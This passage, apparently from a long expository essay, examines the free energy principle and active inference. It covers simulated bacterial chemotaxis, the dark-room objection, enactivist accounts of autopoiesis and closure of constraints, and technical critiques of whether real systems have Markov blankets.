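Tschantz and colleagues made the comparison explicit in a simulation of chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria such as *E. coli* towards a chemical. At each step, the simulated bacterium senses whether the chemical gradient in the direction it is facing is positive or negative. It can then "run", which moves it forward one unit, or "tumble", which points it in a random new direction. It has a prior belief that positive gradients are more likely, and this belief serves as its preference. At the start, it has no information about what running and tumbling do.

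Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions while learning.

| Strategy | Chooses the action that |
|---|---|
| Expected free energy | best combines preferred signals with information |
| Goal-driven | is most likely to produce preferred signals |
| Information-seeking | reveals most about the effects of actions |
| Random | comes up by chance |

For each strategy and each length of training, they trained 300 models. They placed every bacterium 400 units from the source of the chemical and gave it 1,000 steps to get there. During the test, all the bacteria used expected free energy, so that any differences would come from what they had learned.

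The bacteria that used expected free energy during training learned fastest and finished close to the source. The random and information-seeking ones also learned to find it, but more slowly. The purely goal-driven ones hardly improved. After 4,000 training steps, 36% of them failed to show chemotaxis, which Tschantz and colleagues defined as moving at least 50 units towards the source. Every bacterium trained with one of the other three strategies showed it. Extending the training to 10,000 steps made no difference.

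One of the models failed because it had formed the false belief that tumbling was the best way to stay in a positive gradient. It tumbled constantly and never found out that running would have worked. When Tschantz and colleagues gave a similar false belief to a bacterium that used expected free energy, it tumbled for about 900 steps. By then it had little left to learn about tumbling, so running became the more informative option. It ran, found that this kept it in a positive gradient, and continued running.

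The successful models were less accurate than some of the others. Random and information-seeking bacteria learned more about the world in general, while those that used expected free energy learned a lot about running up a gradient and little about anything else. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preferences, the learning shifted towards running down the gradient. The swap in the stomach example changes the animal's behaviour in the same way, but here it also changes what the bacterium learns.

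These results are good evidence that a system with a preference distribution and a model of its own actions can pursue a goal flexibly, and that curiosity helps it do so. They are much weaker evidence about real bacteria. Tschantz and colleagues say they chose chemotaxis because it is simple, and don't offer the model as a biologically realistic account. The random strategy did well partly because there was little to explore. In a larger simulated environment, information-seeking produced considerably more accurate models than random action.

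A real bacterium could climb a gradient by following a fixed rule: run if conditions are improving, and tumble if they aren't. From a distance, its path would look much the same as that of a trained model, so a single successful climb wouldn't establish temporal depth. An experimenter could test for it by swapping the effects of the two actions, if that were possible, so that whatever used to produce a run now produced a tumble. A bacterium with a fixed rule would keep choosing the wrong action, while one that learned the effects of its actions should eventually correct itself.

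### The dark room

Critics of Friston have often argued that a creature that avoids surprise by minimising free energy should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. Such a room is about as unsurprising as a place can be. Hardly any creatures do this, which the critics take as a refutation.

A predictable state can still have high surprisal. A fish out of water is in an improbable state however long it lies there. If the animal in the stomach example stays in a dark room with no food, it can predict with certainty that it will be hungry. The expected free energy of staying is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, which is higher than that of any policy in the table. Once the animal has got used to the room, it also has nothing more to learn there, so no information gain offsets the hunger.

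This reply works, but it depends entirely on the animal's preferences. An animal that preferred darkness and stillness would stay in the room, and some animals do live more or less like that. Kirchhoff and colleagues mention the sea squirt, which is said to eat its own brain once it has attached itself to a suitable spot. They even suggest that adaptive active inference ultimately aims at a perfectly predictable life. They think humans have not achieved this, probably because other people are hard to predict.

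I find that explanation less convincing than the one about hunger. Solitary animals forage too, and anyone who found other people too unpredictable would have good reason to move into the dark room. The dark-room problem doesn't refute the principle, but it does show that "avoid surprise" explains no particular behaviour until someone says what the creature expects, and "expects" here has come to mean almost the same as "wants".

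### Wanting and expecting

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls it an obvious fact of common sense that people can want something without expecting it, or expect it without wanting it. He finds this "deeply incompatible" with the foundations of active inference.

As an objection to expected free energy, this overlooks that the formula contains two distributions, one for what the animal predicts under a policy and one for what it prefers. A prisoner may predict a 1% chance of being free tomorrow, whatever he does, while his preference distribution gives freedom 99%. The large divergence between the two represents his wanting something he doesn't expect. Someone who expects a painful visit to the dentist has the same kind of divergence.

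But then it is doubtful that the preference distribution is a prediction. Suppose the animal in the stomach example got its figure of 0.9 from experience, having been fed on nine of its first ten days. A famine follows, and it goes hungry for 80 days, so it has now been fed on 9 days out of 90. If its preference were an ordinary belief, it would have changed to 0.1 for "fed" and 0.9 for "hungry". Those are the swapped preferences, so the famine would lead the animal to choose the policy that is less likely to feed it.

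To avoid this, the preferred distribution has to resist the evidence. Kiefer notes that active inference models usually hold it fixed while the agent acts. Tschantz and colleagues say that such prior beliefs are false from an objective point of view, and that the organism can make them true by acting. Most philosophers would call a state a desire if it persists when the evidence is against it and leads its owner to change the world to fit it. Calling it a belief lets one equation cover both beliefs and desires, which may be convenient, but the model still treats the two differently.

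The objection is stronger against the version in which a creature's preferences are its own predictions, averaged over its possible actions. If the prisoner predicts a 1% chance of freedom whatever he does, the average is also 1%, so his predictions match his preferences and he should be content. A defender could reply that his model includes older and more general beliefs, such as that people like him are usually free. But those beliefs would have to outweigh what he knows about his own situation, and they would then function as a separate preference distribution. Kiefer may be right that such a distribution isn't a deep feature of the mathematics, but it seems hard to represent frustrated desires without one.

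Byrnes has several other complaints, the best of which concern the word "prediction". A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that is meant to resemble something that will happen later. A thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that it turns on the heater when the room gets cold. Byrnes thinks writers on the free energy principle often blur this difference, and so overlook that the human cortex, unlike a thermostat, can build explicit models and use them to plan.

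The distinction between mere and adaptive active inference partly answers this complaint, because it separates systems that plan from systems that only respond. Byrnes and the defenders of temporal depth agree about which systems are special, but disagree about whether it helps to describe a thermostat in the same terms. As a test, Byrnes suggests connecting two thermostats to one heater, so that it comes on only if both call for heat. Someone who thinks of the thermostats as feedback devices can easily see that the heater will warm the room only to the lower setting, while someone who thinks of them as making two conflicting predictions about the room has to work it out.

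Byrnes also argues that changing one's predictions to fit the world and changing the world to fit one's predictions can't be the same process in the brain. When a ball fails to bounce, the observer learns at once what the correct prediction would have been, but a failed action doesn't reveal which action would have succeeded. The simulated bacterium that tumbled forever, for example, never saw what running would have done. The models partly reflect this difference, because they use variational free energy to update beliefs and a separate quantity, with its own term for information gain, to choose between policies. A single equation can cover both processes, but the brain may still need two mechanisms.

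*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* maintains that none of these arguments is both valid and strong. Byrnes had written that every concrete claim about how the brain works is easier to discuss without mentioning the principle. The reply offers a counterexample in DishBrain, a system in which researchers connected living neurons, grown from human or rodent cells, to a simulated version of the video game Pong. The researchers drew on active inference and reported apparent learning within five minutes of play. This shows that the theory can suggest experiments, but it isn't much of an answer to Byrnes, since one can say that neurons in a dish learned to play Pong, and investigate how, without describing them as minimising anything. The reply also calls active inference already "doomed" as a general theory of agency, because it can't yet handle cases where inference and decisions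 depend intrinsically on context, but expects it to remain useful, as Newtonian mechanics has.

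## Purpose as grounded in a living system's self-production

The philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that a bacterium has goals of its own and that the control centre for Britain's electricity network does not. The centre, near Reading, keeps the network at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand and acts in advance, for instance by ordering a power station in Snowdonia to release water so that millions of people can make their morning coffee at once. It might well pass the test of temporal depth, because it can act on predictions. It also depends on its own success, since a long blackout would eventually shut it down, but Nave still denies that it has goals of its own.

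Nave argues that when the energy runs out, the control centre's copper wires and silicon transistors stay intact, so it can carry on as before once the power returns. A bacterium's membrane and enzymes (proteins that speed up its chemical reactions) are unstable, and it must constantly repair and replace them to survive. Without energy and raw materials, it falls apart for good. The bacterium's activity therefore matters to its own existence, whereas the control centre's activity matters mainly to people who want electricity.

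### Kant's trees and autopoiesis

The idea that a living thing's purpose lies in making itself goes back to Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), where he called organisms "natural purposes". *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains his two requirements for a natural purpose. First, its parts must depend on the whole, as they do in a watch, where each wheel has its shape because of the watchmaker's plan. Second, its parts must produce one another, which the wheels of a watch don't do. A tree meets both requirements. It turns nutrients into its own tissue, and each of its parts survives only because the others do.

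Kant still took the purpose to be only apparent. He thought we can understand how a whole shapes its parts only by imagining that an idea of the whole came first, like the watchmaker's plan, and we find no such idea in nature. Modern defenders of the organisational approach keep Kant's second requirement but drop the plan. They argue that if the parts maintain one another, then the whole and its parts depend on each other, and biologists can investigate the dependence in both directions as ordinary causes.

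The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more exact with the term *autopoiesis*, or self-making. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) break their definition into two conditions. Self-production means that a network of processes keeps regenerating itself, and self-distinction means that in doing so it sets itself apart as a unit. A crystal growing in a solution organises itself, holds together and lasts, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't regenerate the processes that formed it. Di Paolo and colleagues complain that Friston and his collaborators often use "autopoiesis" for anything that organises itself and persists, which would include the crystal.

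Di Paolo and colleagues belong to the enactive approach, which holds that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves. Enactivists use the concept of operational closure to extend autopoiesis beyond chemistry. A network of processes is operationally closed if each process depends on at least one other in the network and supports at least one other. It is precarious if the processes would run down without this mutual support. Food, heat and waste can still pass through an operationally closed network.

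Many processes depend on one another in a circle, though. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds that bring rain. Each stage would stop without the one before it, yet few people think the water cycle has purposes. Nave therefore considers operational closure too weak for the enactivists' own aims and prefers a stricter condition, closure of constraints.

### A cell as a closure of constraints

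Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, distinguish processes from the constraints that channel them. Over a given period, something is a constraint on a process if it affects the process without being changed by it. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because it comes out of the reaction as it went in. Nutrients that the reaction uses up are not constraints on it.

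Enzymes decay over longer periods, so something has to replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if each depends directly on another in the set, each helps to maintain another in the set, and the set can't be split into two closed sets.

| Constraint | What it channels | What helps to renew it |
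|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | Reactions that turn nutrients into membrane molecules | Ribosomes |
| Membrane | The flow of nutrients and waste, which keeps the cell's contents concentrated | Enzymes |
| Ribosomes | The assembly of amino acids into enzymes | Enzymes, working inside the membrane |

If the membrane bursts, the amino acids drift away and the ribosomes have nothing to assemble. The enzymes then decay without being replaced, and without them the cell can't make a new membrane. Suppose a tenth of the enzymes break down every hour. A working cell replaces them, so the number of enzymes stays the same even though only 8% of the original ones are left after a day. If production stops, that 8% is all the cell has left, and it will probably have died long before the day is over.

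The water cycle doesn't meet this definition. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, so they are stages of a process, not constraints on it. The ground and the sun's heat channel the water, but the water doesn't maintain them.

Closure can also be used to draw a system's boundary. In the knee-jerk example, the doctor's hammer was part of the patient's Markov blanket until we added another variable to the model. On Montévil and Mossio's account, the hammer is outside the patient in both models, because the patient's body doesn't build or repair it. The boundary need not be a surface. Some defenders of the free energy principle have treated a Markov blanket as a statistical version of operational closure, but Di Paolo and colleagues point out that many of the processes by which an organism sets itself apart happen deep inside it. Bacteria, for example, defend themselves against viruses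 inside the cell.

This boundary depends partly on the observer. Montévil and Mossio admit that nobody has a complete list of any organism's constraints, so they apply the definition to the largest closed set in the best available description. They also need further rules for symbiosis, where two organisms maintain each other and might otherwise count as one. But a biologist who disputes the boundary can look for a missing dependence, for example by blocking one process and checking whether a certain part still gets repaired.

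### Functions, and what is good for a cell

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) uses closure to define function. A trait has a function if it helps maintain a system's organisation, if that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and if the system makes several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. The heart qualifies because it circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, and the living body in turn maintains the heart.

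| Case | Helps to maintain the system? | Does the system produce it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heart that pumps | Yes | Yes | Function |
| Oxygen in the air | Yes | No | Useful, but no function |
| A heart that fails to pump | No | Yes | Malfunction |
| The heat of a candle flame | Yes | Yes | No function, because the flame has no distinct parts with different roles |

The heart's thumping is a harder case because doctors can use it to diagnose illness and so help to keep the heart going. Mossio and colleagues allow that this might give the thumping a function, which they call secondary. The primary function is the contribution that belongs to the simplest organisation able to maintain the heart. That organisation doesn't include doctors, since hearts were maintained long before doctors existed.

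Reproduction is even harder to explain, because ovaries don't keep an animal alive and so, on this definition, have no function in it. Mossio and colleagues suggest that ovaries have a function in a larger system that lasts over many generations and maintains itself by replacing its members. They concede that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno took up the problem two years later in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011).

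The account is also meant to explain norms, the standards by which a heart can work well or badly. A part exists because the organisation maintains it, and the organisation lasts only if its parts behave in certain ways. According to Mossio and colleagues, this is what it means to say that a part is "supposed" to do something, and the standard comes from the system itself. Saborido and Moreno, writing about malfunction, go further, holding that life itself implies norms that "instantiate objective values".

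The argument seems to establish only that a cell's enzymes must work if the cell is to last. To conclude that the enzymes *ought* to work, we also need the premise that it is good for the cell to last, and facts about what the cell needs don't supply it. The gap is easier to see with a candle flame, whose heat keeps it burning by vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen. Mossio and colleagues count this as closure in the broad sense they used in 2009, and they say that closure grounds norms, so the flame, too, would be supposed to keep burning.

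Mossio and colleagues deny that a flame's parts have functions, since the parts all contribute in the same way. But a difference in roles only distinguishes the contributions without making any of them good. The stricter definition from 2015 probably excludes flames, which don't seem to contain several constraints that rebuild one another. By 2017, in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich considered closure outside biology "highly unlikely", though they still regarded simple self-organising systems as a controversial case. The stricter definition identifies which systems have norms, but it doesn't explain why several constraints should give rise to a norm if one doesn't.

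Living things also do much that doesn't help them persist. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies. If its own persistence is the standard, this looks like a malfunction. We could say that the salmon is maintaining its lineage, but then what is good for the lineage is bad for the salmon, and we can't determine from closure which matters more.

Another problem is that autopoiesis doesn't come in degrees. A starving cell is just as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies, so autopoiesis alone can't explain why starving is worse than being well fed. To solve this, Di Paolo added adaptivity in 2005, which is a system's capacity to regulate its states and its relation to its surroundings so that it turns away from paths that lead towards death. A bacterium that swims towards sugar when its energy is low is correcting its own condition before the shortage kills it. A thermostat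 also corrects its condition, but it won't disintegrate if it fails to do so.

Precariousness and adaptivity together make a fairly good case that a cell has its own standard of success, set by facts about the cell that would be the same if nobody had ever studied cells. A Watt governor's standard, by contrast, depends on what engineers wanted from the steam engine. It doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to care whether the cell meets its standard, or that the cell itself cares. Biologists can call a heart defective without settling either question, but "objective values" is too strong a term for what they have found.

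### Nave's charge against the free energy principle

In *A Drive to Survive* (2025) and the earlier thesis, Nave argues that the free energy principle leaves out this difference between organisms and machines. The principle treats an organism's existence as the stability of certain variables and redescribes that stability as low surprisal. According to the thesis, this is a kind of stability "that could be shared by pendulums and people alike". Ashby had accepted this conclusion decades earlier, holding that a pendulum returning to its resting point differs from an animal adapting to a new environment only in how complicated the process is.

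The example of the cell with decaying enzymes makes the objection more precise. Suppose we record only the number of enzymes in the cell, which fluctuates a little around a constant average. A tank of indestructible beads could have exactly the same steady-state density if a device added or removed a few beads at random and then corrected the total. The surprisal of every state would be the same in both systems, and so would any description based on surprisal. But the cell replaces nearly all of its enzymes within a day, and it must do so to survive.

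A defender of the free energy principle could point out that the cell and the tank look quite different if we also record how fast the cell makes and loses enzymes. So the principle allows for material turnover, but its conditions don't require it, and a modeller has to learn from biology that these rates matter.

This does little harm to the free energy principle as a general description of things. It does more damage to Friston's hope of unifying all adaptive and autopoietic behaviour under a single imperative, "avoid surprises and you will last longer". Nave thinks that anyone who holds on to this hope must either treat talk of goals as a useful fiction or attribute goals to pendulums, which Nave calls "mathematically-motivated animism". Requiring temporal depth would rule out pendulums, which don't plan, but not the control centre near Reading, which anticipates events. Nave sees no more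 reason to credit the centre with a goal than to credit a pendulum with one.

Nave's contrast between organisms and machines is less sharp than it first appears. Some bacteria form spores that can survive for years with hardly any metabolism and start growing again when food returns, much as the control centre restarts after a blackout. Earlier metabolism had to build the spore, so one could say that the bacterium's life as a whole is precarious. But precariousness then belongs to the whole life rather than to the organism at every moment, which makes it less obvious that a dormant spore has its own existence as a goal.

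### Systems that change what they can do

Di Paolo and colleagues raise a different objection, about history. The steady-state version of the principle assumes a fixed list of variables, a fixed flow and a probability distribution that no longer changes. But a caterpillar becomes a moth, a crawling infant learns to walk, and people take up driving. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that these changes alter the constraints and laws that govern the organism, and sometimes the list of variables as well. A moth's wing angle, for example, is a variable that a caterpillar doesn't have.

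They think adaptivity itself conflicts with a steady state. An organism heading towards death has to change direction, and they argue it can only do this by altering the parameters or constraints that determine its motion. So an enactivist who accepts adaptivity can't also accept that the organism remains in a nonequilibrium steady state.

Di Paolo and colleagues discuss one reply, Andy Clark's suggestion that an insect's entire life cycle, including metamorphosis, could be its strategy for minimising free energy. Over this longer timescale, a steady state could contain many temporary patterns of activity, known as metastable states, with the organism switching between them. But the switches would also have to occur with constant long-run frequencies. That condition may hold for someone who alternates between working and sleeping, but not for someone who learns to drive and never loses the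 ability.

A defender could instead claim only that the organism moves from one temporary steady state to another, with no fixed list of them. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that the principle would then not cover the transitions, when most learning and development takes place. They compare this to expecting people to work out the Earth's shape from a theory that assumes it is flat.

The path-based version of the principle is a better reply because it doesn't need a steady state. The position of the bead on a spring, for example, settles into a distribution with a variance of 1. If the spring becomes four times as stiff, the variance falls to 0.25 and the old distribution no longer describes the bead. But we can treat the stiffness as another variable with its own equation, and the flow of the enlarged system is then fixed. If the spring stiffens once and never loosens, the enlarged system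 has no steady state that covers the change, but we can still assign probabilities to its paths. We could handle much of what Di Paolo and colleagues call a change in parameters this way, including the changes in connections between neurons during learning. They acknowledge that a version without the steady state might change the situation.

The path-based version still needs a list of variables, and the harder part of the objection is that new variables can appear. We could include wing variables in the description of a caterpillar because we have seen moths before, but nobody could have listed the variables for an ability that no organism had yet acquired. Nave, drawing on work in theoretical biology, argues that organisms depend on such changes, which no one can state in advance.

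A defender might say that this reflects our ignorance, and that a description of every molecule would never need new variables. But molecules don't stay in the organism. In the example, 92% of yesterday's enzymes have broken down, and some of their material may have left the cell. If the internal states are the states of particular molecules, the cell loses its internal states as it lives. Di Paolo and colleagues note that Friston, in the 2019 monograph, treated this constant exchange of matter as an unresolved challenge and assumed for simplicity that blanket states remain well defined over a suitable period. Coarse variables such as "amount of enzyme" avoid the problem, but development can make them obsolete.

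### Combining the two approaches

Some philosophers want to keep both the free energy principle and enactivism. Kirchhoff and Froese argued in 2017 that the principle on its own would imply that minds exist almost everywhere, and that the enactive notions of autonomy and adaptivity should limit where we apply it. In a 2020 article, Julian Kiverstein gave the principle a larger role. On his account, free energy minimisation explains how a living system sustains its operational closure in precarious conditions, and enactivism adds that the system's surroundings matter to it.

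Kirchhoff and Froese's proposal is easier to defend than Kiverstein's because it takes the biological conditions as given and uses the mathematics to model systems that meet them. Kiverstein's proposal requires that free energy minimisation explain how the cell sustains its closure, and a redescription of the cell's behaviour can't explain that.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) develop a combined account that puts organisation first. They argue that self-production necessarily takes time because constraints act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds. They also distinguish four notions that other writers often conflate.

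| Notion | What a system must do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerate its own constraints while exchanging matter with its surroundings |
| Goal-directedness | Tend to maintain the conditions it needs to survive |
| Agency | Adjust its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen |
| Open-endedness | Rebuild the variables and norms that define its future survival |

On this account, Markov blankets and active inference are "derived modeling tools". López-Díaz and Gershenson, who cite Nave's book, accept that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have probabilistic steady-state descriptions, and conclude that we can't use such descriptions to determine which of these systems produce their own boundaries and constraints. They represent a living system as a network of probabilities that changes with its context and past interactions. This responds to the objection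 from history, and the theory also includes the appearance of new variables, as the last row of the table shows.

López-Díaz and Gershenson present the theory as a research programme that experiments could refute, and they propose provisional signs for recognising each notion in chemical, cellular and artificial systems. Such signs would be useful because people can otherwise apply the word "anticipation" as loosely as they apply "inference". If López-Díaz and Gershenson are right, anyone who wants to show that a bacterium is an agent has to find out which of its constraints it rebuilds, how quickly they decay, and whether its anticipation helps maintain them.

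## Whether real systems meet the principle's conditions

The derivation of the free energy principle assumes that a system has a Markov blanket, meaning a boundary whose state, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about the outside from the inside. Whether a given system has one is an empirical question. Researchers have mostly investigated it in simulations and simple sets of equations, where they can measure every variable, and have found blankets to be rarer than Friston expected in 2013.

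### The primordial soup

In *Life as we know it*, Friston argued that blankets are almost inevitable wherever parts interact only over short distances. Distant parts can't influence each other directly, so whatever lies between them should form a blanket. His proof of principle was a "primordial soup", the particle simulation that Bruineberg and colleagues later criticised.

The soup contained 128 particles, which one can think of as large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three electrochemical states that fluctuated chaotically. Particles repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other more weakly if their electrochemical states matched. A pull towards the centre kept them from drifting away. After about 1,000 seconds of simulated time, they usually settled into a clump that kept moving.

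Friston identified the blanket from his table of influences but didn't check that the inside and outside were independent given the blanket. He did test whether the eight internal particles carried information about the 82 external ones. He summarised the internal particles' electrochemical activity as 32 patterns and looked for the combination of patterns that best matched each external particle's movement. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection but leaves the movements just as smooth.

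Five external particles were more predictable than the most predictable one in the reversed version. Friston put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. That is the probability of six or more, and the probability of five or more is about 0.003, which is still small. Both figures are based on the assumption that the particles are independent, although neighbouring particles exert forces on each other. The movements also weren't predicted from earlier activity alone, because the patterns included internal activity from up to 16 seconds after each movement.

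The result shows that the inside and outside of the clump are correlated, but they would be correlated if they influenced each other by any route. The blanket condition concerns how much correlation remains once we know the state of the blanket, and Friston didn't calculate that.

Friston also "lesioned" the soup by preventing the sensory, active or internal particles from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. The clump lost its structure each time, which he took as evidence that the clump's activity maintained that structure. However, the particles attract each other only when their electrochemical states match, so cutting the electrochemical links also removes the attraction that holds the clump together. We should therefore expect the clump to lose its structure whether or not anything in it appears to infer.

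### A gap in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, divided Friston's 2013 argument into six steps and found gaps in several. The most basic gap concerns the blanket, which Friston had sometimes defined by the absence of direct influence between inside and outside, and sometimes by conditional independence. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other.

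One of their counterexamples has four states, all with equally strong random jostling.

| State | Flow |
|---|---|
| External (η) | −η − ⅔s − ⅔a |
| Sensory (s) | −s − ⅔η − ⅔a |
| Active (a) | −a − ⅔s − ⅔μ |
| Internal (μ) | −μ − ⅔s − ⅔a |

Neither the internal state nor the external state appears in the other's flow, so neither directly influences the other. At the steady state, their correlation is 0.44, and it is still 0.15 when we condition on the sensory and active states. If those states formed a Markov blanket, this conditional correlation would be zero.

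The remaining correlation comes from the past. The sensory and active states influence both the inside and the outside, which take time to respond. Both therefore reflect earlier states of the blanket, which can't be fully worked out from its present state. Similarly, two people who heard the same news on the radio yesterday may have similar worries today, even if we know what is on the radio now.

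This is a particular problem for creatures with memories. Someone who closes her eyes in a familiar room still knows where the table is. Her retinas would be dark wherever the table was, so her present sensory states don't explain why her beliefs match its position. If the blanket consists of states at a single moment, her memory is evidence that she doesn't have one.

Biehl and colleagues also found a system that has a blanket but for which the 2013 argument fails. The external state's flow is −η + a/2, and each of the other three states drifts back to zero independently. The expected external state is a/4. Friston had claimed that the internal state encodes a belief for which the active and internal states descend free energy. But here the internal state is cut off from the other states, so its belief can't follow a. As a changes, the belief's divergence from the posterior changes, and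 so does free energy, but the active state's flow doesn't reflect this.

Later versions of the principle avoid this counterexample by assigning the belief to the *expected* internal state given the blanket states. Biehl and colleagues point out that the blanket states determine this expected state. It is therefore unclear why we should say that the internal states encode the belief. If there is a blanket, the actual internal state can't predict the external states any better than the blanket states do.

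In another example, they describe a system whose flow has the form of a descent on free energy, even though the divergence between the belief and the posterior can be arbitrarily large. If the belief is centred on 10 and the posterior on 0, for instance, the divergence is 50 nats.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied that some of these observations "are correct and none confound the FEP". They agreed that a lack of direct influence doesn't guarantee a blanket, and admitted that early versions hadn't made this clear. They said the principle applies only to systems that meet both conditions. They also argued that the size of the divergence doesn't matter, because adding a constant to free energy leaves its slope unchanged.

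The reply is correct as a claim about slopes, but it weakens the inferential reading, because a creature whose belief is always 50 nats away from the posterior hasn't inferred much. It also narrows the principle considerably. Friston had presented Markov blankets as something to expect almost everywhere, and now a defender has to show that a particular system has one.

### How special the influences have to be

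Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold in about the simplest systems that could meet them, which have linear flows and weak influences between states. Suppose there is one state of each kind. To a good approximation, the correlation that remains between inside and outside given the blanket is

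¼ × (effect of s on η × effect of s on μ + effect of a on η × effect of a on μ)

If all four effects are 0.2, the remaining correlation is 0.02. It is zero only if the two products cancel, or if each blanket state affects just one side. The second case occurs in a one-way loop, where the outside affects the sensory state, which affects the inside, which affects the active state, which affects the outside. Even this blanket generally breaks when the influences are stronger.

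A correlation of 0.02 might be small enough to ignore, so approximate blankets could still exist when influences are weak. The other condition that Aguilera and colleagues examined is a bigger problem. The derivation restricts circulation, the part of the flow that runs at right angles to the slope of surprisal. In the version they mainly consider, states of different kinds can't circulate with each other, so in a weakly coupled system they must influence each other equally in both directions.

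External states can't directly influence active ones, so by this rule active states can't directly influence external ones either. Sensory states can't directly influence internal ones for the same reason. This leaves a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states, with equal influence in both directions at each link. It is hard to see why a state should be called "active" if it can't directly affect the outside. Aguilera and colleagues add that living things depend on unequal exchanges with their environment to keep their insides different from their outsides.

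Friston, Da Costa and Parr had proposed a looser rule, which allows circulation between external and sensory states and between internal and active states. It still forbids circulation between active and external states, so when influences are weak, it allows very little direct action on external states.

The last problem arises even if a system meets all these conditions. According to Aguilera and colleagues, the derivation often treats the average flow of the external state as if it were the rate at which the expected external state changes. Suppose a blanket state b has flow −b and drives an external state η with flow −η + b, with equal jostling on both. The expected external state for a given b is then b/2. When b is 2, the expected external state is 1, so the average flow of the external state is −1 + 2, or +1. But b tends to fall at a rate of 2, so the expected external state tends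 to fall at a rate of 1.

Friston and his collaborators had already said that inference appears only in averages, like those neuroscientists take of a brain's responses over many trials. Aguilera and colleagues reply that we may learn little from such averages about what a system does. They compare this to saying that organisms in a population maximise their fitness on average, which doesn't let us predict what any one of them will do next. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the earlier papers were ambiguous about these rates, but argue that the critics misinterpret how the minima of surprisal and free energy are related.

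### Whether large systems do better

The main reply to these results is that simple systems are unrepresentative. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that a lack of direct influence doesn't guarantee a blanket, and derive the exact conditions under which systems with a Gaussian steady state have one. Under the looser rule about circulation, a blanket exists if the sensory states that circulate with the outside have no statistical ties to the inside, or if their contributions cancel out.

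They argue that this becomes likely in large systems where each state interacts with only a few others. For example, suppose 3 sensory states circulate with one external state, and 3 have statistical ties to one internal state. If both sets of 3 are drawn at random from 10 sensory states, there is a 29% chance that they don't overlap. With 1,000 sensory states, the chance rises to 99%.

But in a system with local interactions, the sets aren't random. Two states on opposite sides of the same patch of membrane tend to involve the same sensory states, however large the rest of the system is. So the argument is weaker the closer states are to the boundary, where a blanket is most needed to separate them. Heins and Da Costa leave the question of whether realistic systems meet the conditions to future research.

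*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) calls the critics' derivations "largely correct" but not fatal. It argues that the state-based version of the principle is unsuited to certain simple systems, and that the path-based version should restore the principle's explanatory power. Sakthivadivel has also proposed "weak" Markov blankets for large systems with sparse interactions, where the boundary screens the inside from the outside only approximately. This is reasonable, since hardly anything in biology is exact, but the proposal needs a limit on how much dependence may remain between inside and outside, because otherwise any boundary that screened a little could count.

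Friston's defenders also objected that living things are neither linear nor at equilibrium. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues therefore tested two nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022). One was a pair of Lorenz systems joined through one variable in each. A Lorenz system is a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Friston and others had found a blanket in this pair after approximating its steady state with a Gaussian distribution. Aguilera and colleagues simulated the pair ten million times without the approximation and found that the inside and outside still depended on each other given the blanket. When they disconnected the two systems, the dependence almost disappeared, as it should.

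The other system was a network of six switches whose chances of being on depended on one another. When the switches influenced each other equally in both directions, the network was at equilibrium and had an exact blanket. When the influences were unequal, it had no exact blanket, and the networks furthest from equilibrium tended to have the most dependence left over. This is a problem for a theory of living things, which are far from equilibrium. But both systems had only six variables, so the results don't show whether blankets appear in large systems.

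### Spots that grow and divide

John Pearson's *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (October 2026) tests a system with about two million variables. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals, a substrate and an activator, that react and spread across a surface. A steady supply replenishes the substrate. The activator converts substrate into more activator and gradually decays. Under some conditions, the activator gathers into spots that grow, stretch and divide. Crowded spots compete for substrate, and some disappear.

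The spots seem good candidates for having Markov blankets. They are compact, they persist for a while, and they interact with their surroundings only through local diffusion. Pearson obtained 96,315 observations, each of one spot at one moment, from 500 snapshots of one long run, and used 2,500 shorter runs as a check.

For each spot, Pearson took the average concentration of activator in its core as the internal state, and the average in a ring just outside it as the external state. The blanket was the flux of each chemical, the net amount crossing the spot's boundary per unit of time.

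Pearson also checked two other conditions that Friston had linked to blankets. The first is that a blanket should change slowly. A spot moved only about 3% of its radius in the time its surroundings took to relax, but the fluxes changed about as fast as the external state, so this condition was only partly met. The second is that sensory and active exchanges should differ. Substrate always flowed in and activator always flowed out, but this follows almost automatically from defining a spot as a region high in activator and low in substrate.

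The main test was whether inside and outside were conditionally independent given the flux. In the longest run, the correlation between them was −0.24, which weakened to −0.19 after controlling for the flux. The square of a correlation measures shared variance, so controlling for the flux removed 38% of the variance they shared. The shorter runs gave between 38% and 40%. This may overstate the reduction, because Pearson combined the two fluxes into one number for this test, and using both separately left a larger correlation.

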